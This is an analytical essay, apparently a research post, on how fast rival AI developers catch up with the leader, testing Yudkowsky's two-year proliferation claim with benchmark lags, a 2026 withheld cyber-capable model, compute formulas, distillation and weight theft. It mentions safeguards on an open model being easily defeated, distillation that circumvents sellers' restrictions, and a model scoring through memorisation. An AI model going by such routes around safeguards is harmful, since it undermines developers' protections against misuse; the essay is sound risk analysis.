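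The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. Epoch AI found that progress at the frontier nearly doubled in speed from April 2024, so a follower four months behind now is further behind in ability than it would have been in 2023. When Epoch launched its index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the task length that METR measures. If that still holds, open models 8 points behind can handle tasks only about a third as long as those the leader can handle.

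The size of the followers' lag matters more for the deadline than whether it is growing or shrinking. Even the longest current estimates are under a year, so the lag would have to more than double to reach two years.

### The leading closed developers

The closest followers are usually other American companies with closed models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 on Epoch's index in April 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 when it came out seven weeks later. Google took the lead with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and lost it to OpenAI after 23 days. These differences are well within the index's margin of error, so in practice the three companies were level.

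The next two developers, Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI, were further behind in spring 2026. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April, matched a score that OpenAI had reached about four months earlier. xAI's Grok 4.3, released the same month, scored below GPT-5, which put it at least eight months behind. It also scored below Kimi K2.6, a model from a Chinese start-up, although xAI is an American developer with very large data centres.

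In November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. On 18 November, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, a slight improvement on its previous best model. Tom's Hardware places Meta behind Anthropic too, but ahead of the Chinese developers. If one of the top three had built a dangerous AI that autumn with the methods they all use, the others might have been weeks or a few months away from doing the same.

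### Have five others caught up within two years?

Item 4 of *AGI Ruin* predicts that two years after the leading actor has the capability to destroy the world, five other actors will have it too. Nobody can test this for AI that dangerous, but it is possible to count how many developers catch up with the best ordinary model. In December 2024, the best released model was OpenAI's o1, which scored about 143 on Epoch's index. By April 2026, eight other developers had models that scored higher.

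| Developer | Model that scored above o1 | Release | Months after o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 5 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | July 2025 | 7 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 11 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 11 |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 12 |
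| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 16 |

The fifth follower caught up in less than half the time that Yudkowsky allows. A few margins in the table, such as Claude Opus 4's lead of half a point, are too small to be certain of. But by June 2026 each of the eight had released a model at least six points above o1.

o1 was arguably not OpenAI's best model in December 2024, because the company announced o3 that month, though it did not release o3 until April 2025. All eight had also passed o3's score by the end of April 2026.

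At least five other developers (Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI) had passed GPT-4 by March 2025, two years after its release. DeepSeek and xAI did so only in the last few months of that period.

More than eight rivals have probably matched o1. Xiaomi, better known for its phones, tied with Moonshot for the best open-weight model in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports that a Stanford analysis lists more than a dozen Chinese organisations that openly publish strong models. Many of those may not have reached o1's level.

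The record also partly supports Yudkowsky's claim that the list of followers will keep growing to include organisations nobody would have expected. xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not exist when he published *AGI Ruin* in June 2022. However, all eight developers in the table are companies with a lot of money and chips. None is a university, hobbyist or small independent group, so the threshold has not yet fallen as far as he expects.

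More people can run a model than can build one. Cottier estimated in 2022 that hundreds to thousands of people had the skill and resources to run a GPT-3-like model on their own set-up. At the time, only well-funded companies and their partners had built one. A model's size also limits who can run it. Anyone can download Kimi K3, but most people who do can't use it, because it takes up about 1.56 terabytes and Mozilla's recommended set-up for running it has at least 64 AI chips.

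### Matching a score and building a dangerous AI

The main weakness of all this evidence is that the followers had help. They knew the leader's result was possible, could read much of the underlying research, and could query the leader's model and train on its answers. Matching the leader's score under these conditions does not show that a follower could have built the same system independently.

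Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the research on scaling behind it, someone else would have taken about six months to discover either a comparable model or the scaling laws it was based on, with a wide 90% range of one to 18 months. Several companies were already well placed to make that discovery, though, and a leader today might have secrets that are harder to rediscover.

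The measured lags apply best to a leader that keeps releasing its models as usual. Yudkowsky guessed that rivals would take three months to catch up with a leader that publishes its work until the danger is obvious, and most of the measured lags are somewhat longer. But his argument is about a careful leader with a dangerous AI, and such a leader would have strong reasons not to release it. Rivals would then have no outputs to copy and might not even know what they were trying to match. They could take much longer to catch up than the measured lags, or much less time if somebody stole the model.

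Nobody has measured a lag for world-endangering AI, and no benchmark tests for it directly. Lags vary by ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists recent findings of six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for working out from photographs how to assemble furniture, both longer than the four months on the general index. If the ability that makes an AI dangerous is one that followers are especially bad at, such as long unsupervised work on unfamiliar problems, the general figures understate the lag. The general figures are also averages, and the deadline concerns a single event. Chinese developers' lag has ranged from four to 14 months since 2023, so a leading developer could not tell from even an accurate average how much time it had.

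## What happened when a dangerous capability was held back in 2026?

The closest real case so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws and at writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to break into a system or take it over. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's exploit-writing ability as one of Anthropic's primary reasons for the restriction.

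According to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, confirmed that the ability was real. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a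 well-defended system.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and puts Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. Nearly all of those benchmarks measure how well a model writes exploits. Epoch AI saw much weaker evidence of a leap in finding flaws, which earlier models already did well. So the ability Anthropic held back was mostly turning a known flaw into a working attack.

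### The followers

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only weeks later, in the same month. The model was about as good at hacking as an early version of Mythos Preview, though clearly behind the version that Anthropic gave its partners. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that in AISI's next round of tests, in May, GPT-5.5 completed the network attack in three of ten attempts, as many as Mythos Preview had in April, while a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six. In June, Anthropic gave vetted organisations a modestly better successor, Mythos 5. Two weeks later, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber was beating Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

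OpenAI also limited its strongest cyber tools to approved users, so this case was less worrying for anyone concerned about developers who catch up with the leader. Open-weight developers can't limit access this way once they have published a model.

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave the institute's first estimate of how far open-weight models lagged. AISI gave each model ten attempts at the network attack and five at each of 70 exercises, which ranged from tasks for a data analyst with no security training to those for someone with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6 (February) on the exercises and Opus 4.5 (the previous November) on the network attack. AISI therefore estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released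 between January and September 2025. CAISI (2026), its American counterpart, also found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6.

These lags are close to the general ones, but both closed models predate the April jump. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat that jump.

In a joint test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, reached step 17 of the network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, 100 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 real flaws in part of the Chrome browser, K3 produced no full exploits, while the best models averaged 20. In July, Drew Dennison, a co-founder of the security company Semgrep, told SC Media that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at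 producing exploits.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to CNA, it used the same underlying model as GLM-5.2, with longer and more varied training on top. Z.ai planned to publish the weights around 28 August, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that it released them after two weeks of checks with vetted security partners. Anyone could then download the model, less than five months after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview.

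### How close was GLM-5.3?

Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, and CNA reports the figures. Anthropic's later analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 29 September 2026), compared GLM-5.3 with the older Mythos Preview. Kumari (*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, 2026) and Tom's Hardware (*Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*) give its detailed results.

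| Test | Tester | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and confirming flaws (CyberGym) | Z.ai | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Progress towards a full exploit (ExploitBench) | Z.ai | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Exploit tasks completed in six hours | Z.ai | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 |
| Full exploits (ExploitBench) | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Taking control of a program (internal test) | Anthropic | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6% |

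GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 only at finding flaws. That result means little because, as Epoch AI judged in June, the best models were already near CyberGym's maximum score. GLM-5.3 was well behind Mythos 5 at writing exploits, even on Z.ai's own figures. It was roughly level with Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests, with differences small enough to be chance. GLM-5.3 was a real advance for open-weight models, since GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both scored zero on Anthropic's internal test.

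Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in making open ones look dangerous. But CAISI had reached a similar view twelve days earlier. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and about four months behind the leading American systems. Four months before August was April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared.

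Epoch AI's October estimate of the lag is longer, at six to seven months. That would put GLM-5.3, at its release, level with the best closed models of January or February, before the jump.

GLM-5.3 also looks weaker on longer attacks. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave it 13 scenarios that each required planning and carrying out an attack in many dependent stages. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). If it had the same number of attempts at each scenario, at most 23% of its attempts succeeded. Mythos Preview had earlier succeeded in 29% of its attempts on the same benchmark, though Irregular may have changed the scenarios since. The difference is modest, but it fits the suspicion that followers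 lag most on long, unsupervised work.

Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 relied partly on memory when it searched open-source code for planted flaws. Much of the code was in its training data, and memorization contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models also rely on memory in this way, which casts doubt on flaw-finding scores in general.

Anthropic's forecast of six to 12 months was too long for the earliest followers. OpenAI was close to the level of Mythos Preview within weeks, and Z.ai took between four and five months if Anthropic's and CAISI's tests are right. But the forecast was about "many" companies, and by early October these tests had shown only two near that level. Others had made their own claims, including the Chinese security firm 360, which said in June that it had built an equivalent system. Nobody had independently verified 360's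 claim.

### What defenders did with the head start

Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws publicly recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks estimated that the newest models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of its usual penetration testing in under three weeks.

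It is harder to say how much of this required a model that attackers didn't have. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent that much on them. The start-up AISLE says even small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, widely used software that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. The model's advantage was probably greatest in sorting the results, because a model that can write an exploit can prove that a flaw is real, which saves people a lot of checking.

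Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody writes a fix and users install it. Fixes for open-source software are often public before users install them, which gives attackers time to study them. In late October, Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could take advantage of this delay. It produced working exploits for six Firefox releases from fixes that had not yet reached users, for roughly $1,000 each. So even if defenders had found and fixed every flaw during the head start, users who were slow to update would still have been exposed.

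Defenders can use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. A critic quoted in the article replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both points are probably right, because a technology company with its own security engineers can do much more with a downloaded model than a hospital with an old network.

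### Were the fears overdrawn?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and supports open models, thought so in the week of the announcement. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he points out that people had called open-weight models extremely dangerous after GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and that both scares passed. He expected open developers to take six to 18 months to reproduce a closed model's abilities and called that delay "a total blessing" because it gives people time to watch the frontier without giving up open models.

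Lambert also expected cost to limit the spread. He guessed that a model like Mythos might have eight trillion parameters and need around 100 high-end chips, costing about $10,000 a day. He expected the best attackers to get better tools, but not teenagers with an internet connection. He said he didn't know, for example, how much specialist training had gone into Mythos or how much of the world's software defenders could repair in a few months. He acknowledged that cyberattacks might eventually make some open releases morally grey.

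GLM-5.3 arrived earlier than the range Lambert had predicted, at least according to the assessments that put it level with Mythos Preview. It also has only 320 billion parameters, a twenty-fifth of his guess, though Tom's Hardware notes that running it at a useful speed still takes enormous computing power. Lambert had expected open models to stay fairly close to the frontier in narrow coding skills while falling behind in general ability, and the cyber results support that prediction.

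His broader point, that a capable open model would be a problem but not a catastrophe, has also held up so far. Anyone has been able to download GLM-5.3 since the end of August, and society has survived. However, the tests of GLM-5.3 took place in isolated environments, so they do not show how much harm attackers have done with it.

### What carries over to AGI

Anthropic's restraint did not stop the developers behind it, as one would expect from Yudkowsky's item 4. But Anthropic held back only the release of Mythos and kept building, so the case is not a test of what happens when a leader stops development.

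The episode is also a weak test of secrecy. Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview could do, OpenAI sold public access to a similar model, and in June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with safeguards against cyber misuse. Even under complete secrecy, some methods would have remained available to rivals. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, which a rival could try without seeing the leader's model.

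Z.ai took more care than the follower Yudkowsky describes. It delayed publication by two weeks, trained the model to refuse malicious requests and reserved the most sensitive functions for verified users. It also had a respectable reason for publishing the weights: small security teams and open-source developers deserve the same tools as the partners of a few large companies. But Fasano and colleagues found the safeguards easy to defeat. So a follower can undo the leader's restraint just by weighing the risks differently.

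A few months helped here because defenders already knew what to do, which is the strongest reason for caution in applying the case to AGI. They could search their code for flaws, and each repair made somebody a little safer, even if thousands of flaws remained. When they missed one, they could usually recover from the damage. A developer with an AGI it cannot yet align may not know what to repair. If alignment has to succeed on the first critical try, five months of partial progress might not help at all.

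## What lets followers catch up with less computing power?

Most followers have far less compute (the computing power used to train and run AI) than the leader. They can still reach the leader's level, because the compute needed for any given capability keeps falling while their own supply grows. A simple formula combines the two trends:

Months to catch up = log₂(1/f) ÷ (1/h + 1/d)

Here f is the follower's compute as a fraction of what the leader used. The compute needed for a fixed capability halves every h months, and the follower's own compute doubles every d months. The number of doublings between the two developers is log₂(1/f), so a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is 3.3 doublings short. If h is 8 and d is 12, better methods make up an eighth of a doubling each month and new chips make up a twelfth. That follower then needs about 16 months to catch up, and one with a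 hundredth of the leader's compute needs about 32.

The formula gives the time a follower takes to reach a fixed level, and the leader may be far beyond that level by then. This is the right measure for the deadline, because an AI able to kill everyone could still do so after someone else had built a better one.

### Better algorithms and data

The eight-month figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The figure covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also improve models a great deal in later stages of training.

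In February 2026, Ho gave a newer estimate in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, where he works. His best guess is that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls tenfold each year, which makes h about 3.6 months. He gives an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold and says his numbers might change from day to day. The table uses his figures and assumes that the follower's own compute doubles every year.

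| Yearly fall in compute needed | h | Catch-up time with a tenth of the compute | Catch-up time with a hundredth | Smallest share that catches up in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Ho's range) | 12 months | 20 months | 40 months | 1/16 |
| 2.8× (the 2024 estimate) | 8 months | 16 months | 32 months | 1/32 |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 3.6 months | 9 months | 18 months | 1/400 |
| 50× (high end of Ho's range) | 2.1 months | 6 months | 12 months | 1/10,000 |

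The range is so wide partly because developers rarely publish how much compute they used, so each estimate rests on a few models. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extending that one comparison to a full year would imply that efficiency improves by a factor of 244 million annually.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, estimates how fast the training compute needed to match earlier models falls. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, Scher found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them and fitted a line through them. The compute required fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold. At those rates, a follower with a tenth of the compute would catch up in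 six to eight months.

A critic commented on the LessWrong version that the method was unreliable because the rates at individual scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The critic also suspected that a few wasteful models, such as Grok 3, had inflated the result, but withdrew this second objection after Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The average dropped to 44-fold, but the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic agreed that threefold a year was too low for catching up and forecast a roughly 13-fold fall over the following year, while Scher's overall guess was 20-fold.

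Ho doubts that new algorithms alone can explain such speeds. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. A tenfold gain each year would make the later model's methods a million times as efficient, but the two designs are not that different. He thinks that better training data, including text written by other AIs, accounts for much of the gain. A follower can pay experts to write such data, generate it with its own models, or buy answers from a leader's model.

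### Cheaper and more plentiful chips

According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute each year. A follower that never raised its budget would therefore double its compute about every 20 months. One that kept a constant share of the world's AI chips would do so much faster, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth in computing capacity at 2.6 times in a year, a doubling about every nine months. (Export controls may keep some followers from buying their share.)

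If h is eight months, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need 19 months on a fixed budget and 14 months with a constant share of the chips. If h is 3.6 months, the times are about 10 and 8.5 months. So if Ho's newer estimate is right, what a follower learns matters much more than how fast it buys chips, provided it starts with a reasonable number.

### Who gains from rising efficiency?

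*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more people can afford it. For example, training a program to label images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance over time, which also helps whoever has the biggest budget.

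In one illustration, a large investor is the first to train a model with a new "Capability X". A company with a moderate budget manages it later, and eventually an individual does too. By then the large investor has moved on to something better, so it may never lose its lead even though all three now have Capability X.

If Capability X is the ability to kill everyone, the access effect is enough for Yudkowsky's argument. The performance effect would reduce the danger only if the leader could use its better AI to protect people from weaker AI. Pilz and colleagues think this might work in cybersecurity, where a stronger model could find flaws before attackers use weaker models to exploit them, but they warn that biotechnology may favour the attacker.

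Their basic model assumes that everyone benefits equally from better methods. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that developers with more compute have benefited much more. They trained small language models and removed advances from the past decade to see how much compute each improvement saved. Ho and colleagues had estimated that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain, even after including improvements they had not tested themselves.

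Most of the missing gain seems to come from methods that save more compute the more a developer uses. The largest saving came from the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to Transformers, the design behind today's language models. When Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to the scale of large training runs in 2023, the total gain was about 3,360-fold, and the first version of the Transformer accounted for 352-fold by itself. They conclude that algorithms for small models have improved at roughly the pace of hardware, far slower than the headline estimates.

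That would make catching up hard for a hobbyist, but less so for a company with a tenth of the leader's compute, which trains at a scale where the gains are large. The evidence is also limited. The experiments were tiny by modern standards and left out the later stages of training, so the results for large models are extrapolated over several orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues had looked for the same effect in their 2024 data and found it negligible.

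Gundlach and colleagues point out that a historical rate used in the formula depends on the baseline it was measured against. As a series of Transformer models grows, its measured efficiency can rise by 63% a year compared with an LSTM but stay flat compared with an ordinary Transformer. Developers can switch to Transformers only once, so past gains over LSTMs do not guarantee the improvements on 2026 methods that a follower would need to match a 2026 model.

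Recent data suggest that such improvements have continued. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, long after the switch to Transformers. The compute needed for a modest score on a general knowledge test fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. But compute explained 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models. So better methods have helped followers reach earlier levels of performance with less compute, but have done much less to help anyone take the lead without a lot of it.

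### Will small developers converge on the leader?

A few months before they published the work on Transformers, three of its authors had argued that small developers would end up close to the leader. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a leader whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000 on training. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The authors measure performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts text, and assume that it follows the formula

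Loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

where C is the effective compute. The loss can never fall below 1.7, because human text is partly unpredictable. The leader gets near that floor first, after which more compute barely helps it, while the meek developer keeps improving. With their figures, the gap is widest a little over three years after $1,000 was enough for a leading model, and then it shrinks. With an older version of the formula, the widest point comes after about ten years.

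The data they collected are mixed. Among models sold at a fixed low price, the best had come much closer to the best models overall. When they compared models by size, which is a better guide to training cost, the gap seemed constant or even growing. They also admit that a tiny difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in ability. For example, a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict a small number of words correctly. A slight advantage may also decide who wins a contest. They are unsure whether the argument holds for models that learn from their own practice, where human text doesn't set a minimum loss.

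*Meek Models* assumes that the $1,000 developer gets the full 2.8-fold yearly gain from algorithms, but the same researchers' later Transformer study suggests that developers at that scale gained far less. Still, the deadline doesn't require followers to catch up with the leaders, only to reach a fixed level of capability.

### Papers, people and proof that it works

Followers get some of their methods from the leader's publications, though fewer than they used to. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. Methods now spread more through leaks, independent discovery and staff who change employers. Mertens and colleagues found that advances shared across the field and advantages specific to one company contributed about equally to making small models more efficient. So a follower can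 miss a good deal if the leader keeps its methods secret.

Knowing that something is possible also helps followers catch up. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, which a second runner managed within weeks of the first. His example in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the outline of the design built a version that scored about 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. It may have used half the compute. Several companies also built "reasoning" models within months of OpenAI's o1. Ho heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic did it in about two weeks.

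A company that knows how to build a model still needs time to train it. Ho points out that even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months for a new training run.

### How distillation works and what it saves

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the original technical sense, the weaker model learns to match the probability that the stronger one gives to each possible next word. Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that people now mostly use the word for the simpler practice of paying to use a stronger model, collecting its answers and training on the text.

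Lambert describes the later steps in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. A developer might collect about a million prompts, send them to the stronger model, and try to obtain its reasoning as well as its answers, which may require getting around the seller's restrictions. The developer then trains its own model to predict that text. Next, it uses a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed.

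Training a model on another model's reasoning can help it much more than training it on answers alone. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested this by training a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, on school mathematics problems. The model solved 3% of new problems when trained on only questions and answers, and 52% to 55% when trained on the worked reasoning of models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. On harder competition problems, though, the reasoning raised its score only from 11% to between 12% and 16%.

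Epoch AI gathered several other pieces of evidence on how much compute distillation saves:

- Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models learned from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. This saved several-fold in pre-training compute on a test of graduate-level science and a hundredfold or more on a mathematics test.
- Olmo 3, a fully open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth as much training text. Distillation was only part of its recipe, so this is an upper limit on what distillation contributed.
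- OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time.

The savings shrink when the student is much smaller than its teacher. R1 scored 71.5% on the science test, while a student with 32 billion parameters scored 62% and one with 1.5 billion scored 34%. Ho would be surprised if a student a hundredth of its teacher's size could keep the same broad range of abilities. Distilled models may also do better on tests than in real use, and OpenAI's mini models are often worse at recalling facts. Even so, Ho thinks distillation can cut the compute needed for broad abilities several-fold, and for narrow ones by more.

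A follower can plausibly obtain enough text to distil a stronger model. About 4 billion tokens (word fragments) were enough to distil R1, and Ho estimates that the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

Some practitioners think distillation matters less than it used to. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra calls it a cheap way to get a model started before reinforcement learning produces the large gains. DeepSeek showed in early 2025 that a model could learn to reason from reinforcement learning alone, though less efficiently. Millidge also points out that American developers pay human experts to write out their reasoning, and that Chinese developers could do the same if they lost access to American models, though it would be slower and more expensive. Zyphra itself trains on other models' outputs,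 so he knows the practice well but also has an interest in defending it.

Lambert agrees that distillation's contribution is shrinking as reinforcement learning grows, and adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) tests a form of distillation in which the student writes its own answers and a teacher corrects them. In that study, no outside teacher saved compute compared with training the student by reinforcement learning.

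Moonshot's Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly at writing exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have distilled it largely from Claude's answers, which would contain little about hacking because Anthropic blocks such requests. If so, a leader can sell access to a model without passing on its most dangerous abilities. But a follower can still develop those abilities itself, as Z.ai did by having GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks.

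### How much does copying explain?

DeepSeek's R1 offers a rough test of the formula. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained it with a tenth of the compute used for o1, although the figure for o1 is speculative. R1 should have taken 16 months to catch up with o1 according to the 2024 estimate of efficiency, or nine according to Ho's newer one. The measured lag was about four months on individual benchmarks and 8.5 on a stricter average of several.

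The stricter result fits the newer estimate without any extra allowance for copying. Copying may still have mattered, because the newer estimates already include its effects. They come from models whose developers read each other's papers, hired each other's staff and trained on each other's outputs, so adding a discount for distillation would count it twice.

Open-weight models in 2026 have lagged by about four months on average, which is also less than the nine months the formula gives for a tenth of the compute. Tuning to public tests probably explains some of the difference. The gap in compute may also be smaller than tenfold for individual training runs. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, but AI companies use most of their compute to run experiments and serve customers. Under the formula, a follower whose training run used a little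 over a third as much compute as the leader's would need only about four months to catch up.

Ho concludes that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't close the gap completely. He sees no reason to expect followers to invent better methods faster than leaders, since Google and OpenAI came up with most of the important ones. Followers can copy leaders, but leaders also read followers' papers and hire their staff. Distillation helps followers more than leaders, but probably not ten times as much. He doesn't rule out a breakthrough that changes this.

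This conclusion is less reassuring about the deadline than it sounds, because it concerns who can compete at the frontier. A method that helps both sides equally leaves the gap between them unchanged, but it still brings the follower closer to a fixed danger threshold. A company could remain permanently behind, as Ho expects, and still build a world-endangering AI nine months after the leader.

### Stolen and released models

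The formula does not apply to a follower who obtains the leader's model. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips, while a cluster of only a few can run it. Followers can download the model if the leader publishes its weights, or they can steal it. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, so a thief could copy a model of that size onto an ordinary hard drive.

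In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less earlier. But someone else had to train and release those small models before a home user could run them.

Stealing code or research notes is less immediately useful than stealing weights, because the thief still has to train a model. But the thief no longer has to rediscover the leader's methods, so the remaining disadvantage is mostly having less compute.

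### What would still work behind a silent leader?

If the leader built a dangerous AI without telling anyone or selling access to it, rivals couldn't learn from its papers or outputs, and might not even know that such an AI was possible. They could still distil the best model on the market, but that would mainly reduce the computing power they needed to match that model, and wouldn't bring them up to the level of the secret one.

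Chips would keep getting cheaper, and researchers elsewhere would keep improving their methods and publishing some of them. The 2024 estimate may reasonably approximate that slower progress, since most of its data come from before distillation was common. On that estimate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in 16 months, and one with a thirtieth in about two years. A handful of well-funded companies could therefore still meet Yudkowsky's deadline. Staff who changed jobs would help them catch up sooner, and theft could let a rival catch up at any time.

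The mechanisms that don't depend on the leader also support the general direction of his claim that weaker and weaker actors will reach a fixed threshold. Barnett warns that a single consumer chip might eventually be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. But nobody knows how far the compute needed for such a model can fall, and if Gundlach and colleagues are right, the smallest developers will gain the least from better algorithms.

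Hobbyists relying on efficiency gains would take much longer than two years to catch up. Suppose a leader spent $1 billion on training and a hobbyist can spend $1,000. On that fixed budget, the hobbyist would need about ten years if efficiency doubles every eight months, and about five years on Ho's newer estimate. Catching up in two years would require efficiency to rise more than 600-fold every year. When Yudkowsky pictured the technology reaching home hobbyists after two years, he must have been relying on somebody leaking or publishing a model, and the hobbyists would still need enough chips to run it.

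## Would the gap grow or shrink once AI does AI research?

The measured lags come from years in which people did most of the research. As AI takes over more of that work, a leader can use its best models to improve the next ones, and keep those models private so that rivals don't get the same help. Writing for Epoch AI in April 2026, Anson Ho thought leaders gained little from this at the time but expected that to change within a few years. The gap in ability could then widen even if followers kept the same share of the world's computing power.

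### The window and the capability gap

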